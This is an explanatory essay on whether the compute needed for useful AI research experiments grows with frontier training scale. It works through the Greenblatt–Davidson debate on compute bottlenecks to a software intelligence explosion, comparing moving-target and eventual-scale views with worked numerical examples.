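# Does the frontier scale of AI training grow with available compute?

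## What is frontier scale, and why does it matter for automated AI research?

Frontier scale is the amount of computation used in the largest AI training runs of a given time. It has risen very fast. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a trend line through twelve representative models. It puts AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, at about 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and the largest runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶. Both figures are rough because developers often don't disclose the numbers, but an error of a factor of three either way would be small compared with the increase.

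Developers are reluctant to put untried methods into runs this expensive, so they test new methods in smaller experiments first and use the ones that work in the large run. Anyone forecasting how fast AI could improve once AI systems do the research themselves therefore has to decide how large an experiment must be to produce useful results and whether that size rises with frontier scale, and forecasters disagree on this.

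### Training runs and the uses of compute

A training run uses a large amount of data to produce a working AI model. The model is a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. Software feeds it examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers to reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure the size of a run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. These totals are so large that they are often compared in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Seven orders of magnitude is a factor of ten million.

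In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) put the peak speed of a common Nvidia training chip at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and assume that large pretraining runs achieve between 15% and 35% of that. At 35%, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 such chips for about a hundred days.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists three uses for a laboratory's chips: inference (running finished models for customers, for example to answer questions or write code), research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. Capability research includes the final training run, which produces the model that the company releases. It also includes all the work before that run, such as trials at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and training models that are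 never released. Final runs took less than half of research and development spending on compute at all three companies that Denain and Wu examined.

"Research compute" means the compute used for experiments, not for final runs or serving users. In a typical experiment, a researcher tests one proposed change, such as a new filter for the training data, by training one small model with it and another without it and comparing the two. If the change helps, the researcher tries it again at a larger size. Epoch AI notes that the trials that prepare for a final run are called "derisking runs". They let researchers catch mistakes in smaller runs, where a mistake at a hundredth of the size wastes a hundredth as much compute.

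### Algorithmic progress and its two inputs

Experiments are meant to yield algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI explains this with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical. Using more compute moves a developer up a sloping line, and a better method shifts the whole line to the left. If a new method reaches the old capability with a third of the compute, a laboratory that uses as much compute as before is in the same position as if it had tripled its chips under the old method. Researchers call compute adjusted in this way "effective compute".

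The gains are large but poorly measured. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the much newer gpt-oss-20b took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms in the strict sense.

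Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this progress as the output of two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. The labour consists of having ideas, choosing among them, writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results, while the compute runs the experiments. Human researchers have always supplied most of the labour, and as long as they did, there was little reason to ask what would happen if one input became thousands of times more plentiful than the other.

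### When labour becomes abundant and hardware does not

Automated AI research makes the question pressing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that can do all the work of AI research and development. Such systems would improve AI software, which here means nearly everything except hardware, including network design, training methods, data, and the tools around the model. Better software would make the automated researchers more capable, or cheaper to run and so more numerous, and they would then improve the software further. If progress kept accelerating this way without additional hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

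Assuming fixed hardware is a simplification, and Forethought grants that the stock of chips would probably keep growing. The simplification is still useful because new software can feed back into research almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years to design and build.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's present compute could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs. The leading companies now employ thousands. But the number of chips available for experiments would not rise with the workforce, and might even fall, because automated researchers also run on chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates three uses of compute: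 running automated researchers, running experiments, and training.

So experiments might become the limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection fairly, though it concludes against it. The objection is that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to learn whether their ideas work. They can use their compute more efficiently, but only up to a point. Past that point, additional researchers have no compute to test their ideas. Easy discoveries also come first, so each further discovery tends to need more experiments than the last.

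*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that thirty digital copies replaced each employee, with every copy thinking thirty times faster than a human, which amounts to 900 times the labour. The main lesson was that compute for experiments would probably still hold progress back. Five people answering a hypothetical question is thin evidence, and progress can speed up a great deal before a bottleneck limits it. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same total compute as a present-day laboratory but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects that company to make far less progress than the laboratory should also expect a laboratory with many fast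 automated researchers to make far more.

In economic terms, this disagreement is about whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements in AI research. Two inputs are substitutes when plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when a haulage firm short of lorries sends its goods by rail. They are complements when each is of little use without the other. The same firm gains something from a second shift of drivers for its lorries, but nothing from a tenth. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, with values above 1 indicating substitutes and values below 1 indicating complements. If labour and compute are complements, AI research faces a compute bottleneck, meaning that a fixed stock of chips caps the pace of progress, however many researchers there are and however good they become.

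Forethought points out that when methods become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, provided that the models in those experiments stay at the same level of capability. By that measure, the number of experiments grows during a software intelligence explosion even if the hardware doesn't. A sceptic can answer that what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, not the number at a past level of capability. Near-frontier experiments are those that use some set fraction, for example 1%, of the compute of a frontier training run.

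Whitfill and Wu count the full-sized trials a laboratory can run by dividing its research compute by the compute of its training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from a trial at a thousandth of full size, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A laboratory with equal amounts of research and training compute could then run one full-sized trial or a thousand small ones. Better algorithms don't change this count, because they raise the effective compute of the experiments and the full-sized run by the same proportion.

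### Three meanings of the scale that matters

A count of near-frontier experiments needs a reference size, and people who talk about "the frontier" may have any of three in mind.

One definition of frontier scale is the size of the largest training run anyone has done so far. This measure is the same for every laboratory, and it rises whenever someone does a larger run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows how far it can rise, since a laboratory with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could simultaneously do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. OpenAI probably had more chips than that by the end of 2025.

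Frontier scale can also mean the size of the next run that a particular laboratory plans. This is the size that matters in an engineer's daily work. Epoch AI observes that the richest laboratories may train at many times the size their poorer rivals can afford. A laboratory's training runs can also shrink from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

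The last is the run that will produce the system a forecast is about, such as the first fully automated AI researcher. Its size is the eventual scale, which nobody knows. It depends on how efficient methods have become by then, and could be close to the size of today's largest run or many orders of magnitude larger.

The same experiment can be close to frontier scale by one of these measures and far from it by another. Suppose an experiment uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the largest run to date used 3 × 10²⁶. Suppose also that a smaller laboratory is preparing a run of 3 × 10²⁵, and that the first fully automated AI researcher will come from a run of 3 × 10²⁹. The last number is only illustrative.

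| Yardstick | Size of the run (FLOP) | Experiment's share of it | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run to date | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1% | 2 |
| Smaller laboratory's next run | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 1 |
| Eventual scale | 3 × 10²⁹ | 0.001% | 5 |

If the largest run grows about 3.5-fold a year, the rate in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, it will reach 3 × 10²⁸ in a little under four years. Repeating the experiment at its original size would then put it four orders of magnitude below the frontier instead of two, but it would still be five below the eventual scale.

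Even the size of a single training run has become harder to state. A model first learns from a huge body of text and other data, a stage called pretraining. Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in the later stages, according to Epoch AI. The later stages now use a much larger share, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good results. An experiment can therefore come close to a flagship model in pretraining compute but fall far short of it in reinforcement learning. Models also use more compute after training, because they generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the total FLOP of the training run doesn't include this.

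### The two views

Chan and colleagues judge, on limited data, that a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but they say it is unclear whether experiments do. The answer also affects whether the ten-million-fold rise in research compute since AlexNet allowed many more useful experiments or only a few more.

On the moving-target view, experiments must be close to frontier scale to be useful, so they must get larger as the largest training runs do. Extra compute therefore allows few additional useful experiments when the frontier grows with it.

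On the eventual-scale view, an experiment's relevance depends on how close it is to the scale at which developers will train the systems being forecast, not on how close it is to today's largest run. On this view, growth in compute helps because it lets laboratories run more experiments at any given size, as well as larger ones closer to that eventual scale.

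## Does a ten-million-fold rise in compute show that experiments are not a bottleneck?

The compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and 2025, and in 2025 laboratories still wanted both more chips and more researchers. In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt used this history to argue that automated researchers could greatly speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks, replied with a version of the bottleneck objection in which progress is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments, which hardly changed over the period, rather than by total compute.

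### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt uses the history to support a thought experiment. Greenblatt and Lifland compare three companies with the same total compute, ten million H100-years (the work ten million H100 chips do in a year). The companies differ in how many researchers they have, how good those researchers are and how much time they have.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
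|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100-years per researcher-year | about 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

The last row is calculated from the others by division. NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future with a human staff, and AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI systems have taken over the research. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 copies of a system that matches the best human researchers and thinks fifty times as fast. SlowCorp differs from NormalCorp in the opposite direction. It has a fifth as many people, they have a fiftieth of the time, and none is better than the median.

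The thought experiment includes SlowCorp because most people find it easier to judge than AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in at most about a tenth of its year, or roughly five weeks. He reasons that if going from NormalCorp to SlowCorp slows progress tenfold, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed it up by at least a similar factor, and his best guess is a speed-up of around 20. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do badly but expects little from automation has to explain why the returns to better and faster labour run out at about the level of present-day human researchers.

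Under Greenblatt's assumptions, the two steps in the table are roughly the same size, even though the workforce grows fiftyfold on the way up and shrinks only fivefold on the way down. He chose different multiples because large teams duplicate work and get in each other's way. He assumes that multiplying a small workforce by five is worth a factor of 5^0.7, about 3.1, and that multiplying a large one by fifty is worth a factor of 50^0.3, about 3.2.

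He also asks readers to ignore that the set-up would let a company with fifty years do very long training runs on few chips. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* found this hard to ignore, and imagined a company that runs 200,000 chips for fifty years while its staff work about 200 hours in total, spread evenly over the period. That is close to the number of hours in SlowCorp's week, yet the commenter expected this company to get much more done. If the commenter is right, part of SlowCorp's apparent handicap comes from having to use 500 million chips in a week, and that part is not evidence about the value of labour.

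### Why the loss might be larger than the gain

Greenblatt discusses several reasons why the two steps might differ. The one that leads to the argument from history is about how firms choose their inputs. Suppose a wheat farmer has bought enough land and water that neither is in short supply. The harvest would collapse with a hundredth of the water, but a hundred times as much water would add very little. An AI company may be in the same position if it spends on chips and salaries until another dollar brings the same benefit either way. This would explain why the returns to labour might run out near today's level, since the company chose that level.

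He has two answers. One is that AI companies can't buy what automation would supply, because no one they could hire, at any salary, thinks fifty times as fast, so their budgets don't show what that speed would be worth.

The other answer is based on the rise in compute since AlexNet. Suppose there were only a narrow range of mixes of labour and compute in which neither is a hard limit on the other. A field whose compute grew by over seven orders of magnitude should then have left that range at some point. Either researchers in 2012 had so few chips that more colleagues would have been useless to them, or researchers in 2025 had so many that more chips would have been useless. Neither seems to be true. Greenblatt concludes that the range must be wide, and that there is no particular reason to think today's companies are at its edge.

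Labour grew as well, so the argument depends on the ratio of compute to labour. Greenblatt estimates that the number of people working on frontier AI research grew by three or perhaps four orders of magnitude over the period, or by about two after adjusting for quality and for the losses of working in parallel. Compute per researcher would then have risen at least a thousandfold. In the table, AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times less compute per researcher-year than NormalCorp. Measured in raw compute, automation would therefore mostly return the field to ratios it has already been through, at which research went well enough.

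This seriously weakens one form of the bottleneck objection. Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula that holds the elasticity of substitution constant. Critics of the software intelligence explosion had applied this formula to AI research with an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing. Forethought calculates that, with equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour on fixed compute could then speed up progress only about sixfold. But the formula treats the two inputs alike, so unlimited compute with a fixed workforce could also speed up progress only about sixfold.

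Suppose the formula's inputs were in balance when AlexNet appeared in 2012, and that compute then grew ten-million-fold while effective labour grew tenfold. The formula implies that doubling compute once more would speed up progress by about 0.2%. If the benefit were that small, it is hard to see why researchers would keep asking for chips or companies would keep paying for them. Davidson found Greenblatt's argument compelling as an objection to this simple version of the formula, and it moved him further towards thinking that labour and compute can replace each other fairly well.

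### The reply from near-frontier experiments

Davidson then asked what would happen if the objection used a different input. In premises, the revised argument goes like this:

1. Algorithmic progress needs cognitive labour and experiments that are informative about frontier training runs.
2. An experiment is informative in this way only if it uses at least some set fraction of a frontier run's compute, for example 1%.
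3. Frontier runs have grown about as fast as the total compute of the laboratories that do them.
4. So the number of informative experiments a laboratory can run has not risen by many orders of magnitude.
5. So the years since AlexNet are not a case in which one essential input became millions of times more plentiful and the other still failed to become a hard limit.

Davidson gives the number of near-frontier experiments as

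E = 100 × C_t / C_f

where C_t is the laboratory's total compute and C_f is the compute of its frontier training run. The 100 is there because each experiment uses a hundredth of a frontier run. E is an upper limit, since a laboratory that ran this many experiments would have no compute left for anything else.

Suppose a laboratory has C_t = 1,000 and C_f = 100, in any unit of compute. One near-frontier experiment uses 1 unit, so E is 1,000. If both quantities grow ten-million-fold, the laboratory has 10 billion units, but a near-frontier experiment now uses 10 million of them. E is still 1,000 because the whole increase has gone into making each experiment larger. If the necessary size had stayed the same, the laboratory could have run 10 billion experiments.

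E would be the same before and after the increase with any fixed threshold, not only 1%. With a threshold of 0.1%, for example, it would be 10,000 both times. But if the threshold fell from 1% to 0.01% of a frontier run over the same period, because researchers learned to rely on smaller experiments, E would rise a hundredfold with no change in the ratio of C_t to C_f.

The third premise is a claim about what laboratories have done, and it could be false. Davidson's article had described near-frontier experiments more loosely, as ones that use 1% of a laboratory's compute. A laboratory can always run exactly a hundred of those, however its chips or training runs change, so a count based on that definition can't be evidence of anything. Dividing by C_f gives a count that can rise or fall, and that could be checked against records. Davidson guesses that it fell a little, because training runs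 grew faster than the compute that laboratories had for experiments.

Changing the input to E, the number of near-frontier experiments, corrects the simple version's wrong prediction. If the elasticity is still 0.7, the inputs were balanced in 2012, and effective labour has since grown tenfold (Davidson's rough estimate) while E has stayed the same, then doubling E would now speed up progress by about 60%, and doubling labour by about 20%. A laboratory would therefore want more of both, as real laboratories do. It would also have to keep buying compute as chips got cheaper, to stop E from falling as its training runs grew.

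Under the same assumptions, even unlimited automated labour would make progress only about 2.3 times as fast as it is now, or about six times as fast if the inputs are in balance today and were not in 2012. Greenblatt's best guess was 20 times. These ceilings depend on an elasticity that comes from factories and may not apply to AI research, but they show how much can depend on a choice of units that seems minor.

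The history alone isn't enough to settle whether experiments are a bottleneck, because how reassuring it is depends on which experiments count, and that is the point in dispute. Raw compute per researcher has risen since AlexNet, and automation would reverse that rise, so there is past experience to go on. Near-frontier experiments per researcher have fallen, because the number of researchers grew and E did not. Automation would reduce that ratio by a further factor of thousands, far beyond anything the field has been through.

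Davidson put forward this near-frontier version as the best form of the bottleneck objection, though he does not think it decisive. In his exchange with Greenblatt, he complained that its defenders had been vague about how compute limits progress, and he suggested that this version stated their view better than the simple formula. Greenblatt answered that he had not seen anyone but Davidson articulate it and did not yet understand it well enough to address it. But he questioned why the size of current training runs should matter, except for how close it is to the scale at which developers will eventually train the systems in question.

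In Forethought's article, Davidson calls the near-frontier reply unconvincing because researchers might be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. He also thinks the reply "proves too much". He estimates that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell significantly over ten years. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. He still takes compute bottlenecks seriously, and tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone will raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year despite them.

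### A cap at AlexNet's size

As compute grew, laboratories could run both more experiments and larger ones, so the historical record mixes the two effects. Davidson separates them with a counterfactual in which compute grew just as it did, but nobody was allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet. He finds it much more plausible that additional compute would have stopped helping in this world, because there would not have been enough people to plan all the experiments.

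Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which an H100 running at a third of its peak speed can do in about 25 minutes. NormalCorp's ten million chips could train around 200 billion such networks in a year, or about 50 million for each of its 4,000 researchers. No one can think up 50 million experiments a year or read all the results. If compute would have been useless beyond some point under the cap, then it kept its value in the actual world because experiments could get larger, and the argument from history is much weaker.

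Greenblatt was not sure about the analogy, because researchers under the cap could have had a program plan their experiments. A researcher describes a very large space of possible network designs and training settings, and the program trains a batch, scores the results, varies the best ones and repeats, much as evolution does. One person can run almost any number of experiments this way. Davidson agreed that this changes things.

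He also agreed about a related case. Greenblatt's thought experiment has a variant with aliens who have as much compute as humans but think fifty times more slowly, and whose best researchers only match the median human researcher. NormalCorp would look to these aliens roughly as AutomatedCorp looks to people today. They could ask whether so much extra labour would help, and they would have as much reason as people today to suspect that returns run out at their own level. Greenblatt argues that because the aliens would be wrong, people today should be slow to assume that returns run out at the human level.

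Davidson answered an earlier version, with aliens ten times slower, by saying that we can tell our situation apart from theirs. On the near-frontier view, the aliens would have more compute than they had time to write experiments for, so they would not ask for more. Human researchers do ask for more, which suggests that experiments already limit them. But Davidson also found the near-frontier view implausible here, because the aliens could still use extra compute for automated search or to run all their experiments at large scale. He gave the example of biological evolution, which got results from a very large number of trials with almost no thinking. He called the aliens probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier view. A defender of that view could still accept the odd consequence that more compute would not help the aliens.

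I think the concession about search is narrower than it looks.

Automated research would need to make up for scarce compute with plentiful thinking, the reverse of what automated search does. Davidson said he wasn't sure what would play the role of search there, but his article lists some candidates, such as designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale and stopping unpromising ones early. In the extreme, AI systems could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning and need no separate experiment, though he says this would not be feasible in practice. After talking to AI researchers about the realistic options, he thinks it implausible that the maximum speed-up is below tenfold. That is an informed guess, and evidence from the years since AlexNet can't confirm it, because compute per researcher was rising then.

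### The time the field had to adapt

Another commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised a separate objection, which applies even if raw compute is the right thing to count. The commenter argued that compute rose by seven orders of magnitude over more than a decade, so the field had time to adjust its methods to each new ratio of compute to labour. SlowCorp has no time to adjust, because it has only a week to use its 625,000 chips per researcher and an ordinary pretraining run takes longer than that.

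The commenter then imagines a SlowCorp in a world where researchers had always been this scarce. Training runs there would be far more parallel and would finish in a day. Developers would have spent much more on automating the routine work of tuning settings and analysing how results change with scale. This SlowCorp would still progress more slowly than real companies do, but much faster than a SlowCorp placed in the present.

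So SlowCorp is held back by both a shortage of labour and methods designed for a different mix of inputs. AutomatedCorp would have plenty of labour but no matching advantage in methods, since its methods would also have been designed for a different mix. A fair comparison would use the adapted SlowCorp, and the commenter admits to having no idea how fast that company would be. This objection weakens Greenblatt's factor of ten but doesn't provide another estimate.

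The history is also limited as evidence, because a field that adapts over a dozen years may never meet a hard limit but could meet one if its labour multiplied within months. Forethought cites a hypothesis from the economist Chad Jones that in the short run, firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers because they have too little equipment. Over a longer period, the hypothesis goes, they invent ways of producing that suit the new balance of workers and equipment, and the bottleneck eases.

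Davidson expects automated researchers to make that adjustment quickly, perhaps in days or weeks, because they think so fast. The commenter also doubts that the mismatch would hold AutomatedCorp back for long, given how much working time it has. That seems right for the thinking and coding involved. But researchers would also have to learn which low-compute experiments they can trust, by running the high-compute ones too and comparing the results. Those comparisons take compute and calendar time however fast the researchers think.

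Coordination could also take time. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the means of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Those means have usually improved fast enough that a lack of inputs was the more important limit, but they might not keep up if automation made inputs grow extremely quickly. A third commenter on Greenblatt's piece thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one, because a thousand AI research groups working in parallel might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt accepted that the losses could be severe, but noted that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also fifty times faster. Even if having fifty times as many workers sped up research only fivefold, the gain from faster thinking would remain.

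## Why might only closeness to the eventual training scale matter?

Someone forecasting when AI systems will take over AI research cares about the improvements that help to build such a system. An experiment is useful to the forecast if its result still holds at the size of the training run that produces that system. This is the reasoning behind Greenblatt's question, in the comments on Greenblatt and Lifland's article, about why today's largest run should matter. Similarly, the value of a wind tunnel test depends on how closely the model resembles the aircraft the designers mean to build, whatever the size of the largest aircraft now flying.

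On this view, the relevant scale did not change while compute rose by seven orders of magnitude. Greenblatt treats improvements as factors that multiply. If one method halves the compute needed for a capability and a later method halves it again, the eventual run needs a quarter of the compute, even if the world's largest run was tiny when researchers found the first method. Davidson replied that he would expect the compute needed for "frontier-relevant" experiments to have grown along with training runs.

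They may be answering different questions. A company that has to release a model next spring needs methods that work at that model's scale, and its engineers will judge experiments by that standard. Greenblatt can accept this and still think it is the wrong standard for forecasting a later system. But the questions are connected in practice, because companies mostly pay researchers to improve the next model, and the eventual system will use whichever of those improvements still work.

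### If results did not carry over

One commenter defended the engineers' focus on closeness to the final training scale. Many ideas that looked promising on small budgets have given no gain at larger scales, or have done harm, so developers test new methods close to the scale they care about. The commenter, who had not worked at a leading AI company, guessed that this usually means within two orders of magnitude of the final run.

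Greenblatt replied that this claim leads to an absurd result. If findings never carry across a gap of one or two orders of magnitude in compute, and powerful AI will need that much more compute than today's largest models, then all algorithmic progress so far is irrelevant to powerful AI, and the field will have to start again at that scale.

We can check this reasoning against the past. The largest runs have grown by about nine orders of magnitude since AlexNet, so if findings stopped holding after two orders of magnitude, laboratories would have replaced their methods several times. But Greenblatt points out that they still use transformers, the network design behind most language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each input. He also lists batch normalisation, a technique that makes training more stable.

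Greenblatt also objects to what the moving-target view implies about the output of research. Davidson's formula has one output, algorithmic progress, and two inputs, labour and near-frontier experiments. But if findings stop applying as training runs grow, progress in 2015 and progress in 2025 are different goods, like better canal boats and better lorries, and nobody can add them into one total. Greenblatt grants that this is partly true, since improvements often fail to transfer, but he thinks it can't be wholly true.

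The reductio works against the strong claim, but a defender of the moving-target view doesn't need that claim. Transformers are still in use partly because researchers tested them again at each larger size, dropping many other ideas on the way. The surviving methods show that something found in a small experiment can work at a much larger scale, but not that anyone could have told them from the failures using small experiments alone. Someone could hold that finding ideas takes little compute, while confirming them takes a lot, and more as runs get larger.

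### Accumulating gains and "fishing out"

One reply to the reductio was to concede that existing progress would still matter for powerful AI, but argue that although gains accumulate, each new one takes more resources than the last. Economists have long had models of this effect, and the reply cited Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, as an example. The literature calls the effect "fishing out", because the first people to fish a pond catch the easy fish and later ones have to work harder for each catch.

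Jones was responding to growth models that predicted "scale effects", meaning that a larger research effort would make an economy grow permanently faster. Records from industrialised countries did not fit this, so he changed the model. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes its central equation as

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the stock of ideas and R is research effort. For AI, A could stand for the efficiency of training methods. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how much harder the next proportional improvement becomes as A grows. If β were zero, a constant research effort would keep A growing at a constant rate forever. If β is above zero, the same effort brings slower and slower growth.

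Jones's clearest example is the density of transistors on computer chips. It doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Jones calculates a β of about 0.2 from this. For the American economy he gets about 3, assuming λ is 1.

Suppose AI methods become 1,000 times more efficient and a laboratory wants to keep improving them at the same yearly rate. If λ is 1, the laboratory needs about four times its original research effort when β is 0.2, 1,000 times when β is 1, and a billion times when β is 3. Only the last case is strictly fishing out, because past discoveries make even a fixed amount of new improvement harder to produce. In the case of chips, past discoveries made researchers more productive, but not by enough to keep up the doublings without more researchers.

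Neither value is an estimate for AI, but the form of the equation shows that this reply fails to defend the moving-target view. Difficulty in the equation depends on A, which is how much researchers have already found, and not on the size of the largest training run. Suppose two laboratories have identical methods, but one plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and the other a run of 10²⁸. On the moving-target view, the second laboratory needs experiments a hundred times larger. In Jones's model, both face the same difficulty because they have the same stock of ideas.

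The model also sets no limit on useful research. If research effort grows ten-million-fold, the extra effort still produces improvements, but at a diminishing rate. Greenblatt can accept these ordinary diminishing returns without treating the frontier as special.

Counting only near-frontier experiments is also hard to reconcile with fishing out, the idea that improvements get harder to find. If they do, steady progress requires some input to keep growing. Davidson argues that the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow, so the growing input must have been either researchers or total compute. If it was total compute, the smaller experiments were useful after all. If it was researchers, labour made up for a shortage of near-frontier experiments, as optimists about automated research expect it to do.

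A modified version could support the moving-target view. If the easy discoveries were the ones visible in small models, and the remaining ones only show up in large models, the extra effort would have to go into larger experiments. Davidson gave a reason to expect something like this. He asked whether researchers could have developed tool use, reasoning models or training on human feedback through any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He thought such models might be too weak to learn these things, in which case the experiments would give no signal.

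That is a good reason to think some experiments have to be large. But the limit in his example is a minimum level of ability, which doesn't rise when someone trains a bigger model. A model that is capable enough to learn tool use today will still be capable enough next year. The limit would appear to rise only if each new kind of improvement needed a more capable model than the last, and if laboratories got those models by enlarging their training runs.

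When hardware is fixed, the required size of an experiment in Davidson's count stops rising once training runs stop growing. In the modified version, it could keep rising as researchers use up the discoveries that smaller models allow. Better methods would tend to lower it, since they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

### Three experiments at two dates

This example compares how three experiments, of 10¹⁹, 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP, rate under the two views. Greenblatt assumes that developers will train an automated AI researcher with about 10²⁸ FLOP. The experiments are rated at two dates, when the largest training run is 10²⁵ FLOP and when it is 10²⁷ FLOP. If frontier scale grows 3.5-fold a year and was 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, those dates are roughly 2023 and 2027.

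| Experiment (FLOP) | Distance from the 2023 frontier | Distance from the 2027 frontier | Distance from the eventual scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 6 orders below | 8 orders below | 9 orders below |
| 10²³ | 2 orders below | 4 orders below | 5 orders below |
| 10²⁶ | 1 order above | 1 order below | 2 orders below |

Under Davidson's 1% threshold, an experiment counts if it is no more than two orders of magnitude below the frontier, so the middle experiment counts in 2023 but not in 2027. Yet a result obtained in 2023 would provide the same evidence in 2027 about what works at 10²⁸ FLOP. On the eventual-scale view, the experiment's value for the forecast hasn't changed.

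Suppose that at each date a laboratory has as much research compute as the largest run uses. In 2023 it can run 100 experiments of 10²³ FLOP, and in 2027 it can run 10,000. On the moving-target view, the number of useful experiments is still 100, because each must now use 10²⁵ FLOP. On the eventual-scale view, the laboratory can either run 10,000 experiments at the old size or use the same compute for ten experiments of 10²⁶ FLOP, which nobody could have run in 2023.

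Whether the eventual-scale view is more optimistic depends on how fast the value of an experiment falls with distance from that scale. Under the same 1% threshold, only the largest experiment would count, and nobody could have learned anything useful before about 2025, which is Greenblatt's absurd result again. The eventual-scale view avoids this result only if the value of an experiment falls gradually.

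Suppose, for illustration, that what researchers learn from an experiment halves with each order of magnitude between it and the eventual run. The 10²³ FLOP experiment is then an eighth as informative as the 10²⁶ FLOP one and uses a thousandth of the compute. As long as the small experiments don't just repeat one another, a laboratory learns 125 times as much per FLOP from them. If what researchers learn instead falls tenfold with each order of magnitude, the laboratory learns the same amount per FLOP at both scales.

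Davidson said that any view on which compute can be a hard bottleneck has to assume this second rate of loss, at least below some size. Greenblatt found that rate somewhat implausible for experiments that are small relative to the frontier but large in absolute terms. Settling the disagreement requires evidence about how well methods carry over to larger scales. The rate of loss matters more than whether experiment size is measured in absolute terms or relative to the frontier, because a steep enough loss makes small experiments nearly worthless either way.

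### An unknown target that falls

The weakest point of Greenblatt's position is that nobody can look up the eventual scale, though a forecaster can estimate the size of the largest run to date. His figure of 10²⁸ appears in a footnote to Greenblatt and Lifland's article, where he compares AI systems with people. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at around 10²⁴ FLOP and expects training an AI researcher to take much more, while running one will take about as much computation as a human brain uses. He calls this picture roughly right but "not super clear cut".

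An error in this number shifts every distance in the table's last column by the same amount. If the eventual scale is 10³⁰, the three experiments are eleven, seven and four orders of magnitude away. The ranking of the experiments and the conclusion that a result from 2023 is worth as much in 2027 stay the same. But how much the field can learn at present depends on the number. Most current experiments might be close enough to be informative if the target is 10²⁷, but too far away if it is 10³⁰.

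The target also falls as methods improve. In Greenblatt's scenario, the company with automated researchers can train a model of roughly GPT-4's ability with about 5 × 10²² FLOP, 1/200 of the 10²⁵ used above as the frontier for 2023. This takes a hundred H100 chips about a week. He expects this model to be worse than GPT-4 at predicting text but to make up for it in other ways.

The compute needed for an automated researcher should fall too, though it isn't always clear whether an estimate already allows for this. Greenblatt's figure seems to, since the company in his scenario has made much algorithmic progress by the time it trains the system. If so, frontier scale would reach 10²⁸ FLOP a little under three years from 2026 if it kept growing 3.5-fold a year. That is shortly before he expects compute growth to slow, around 2030, because of its cost and limited chip factory capacity.

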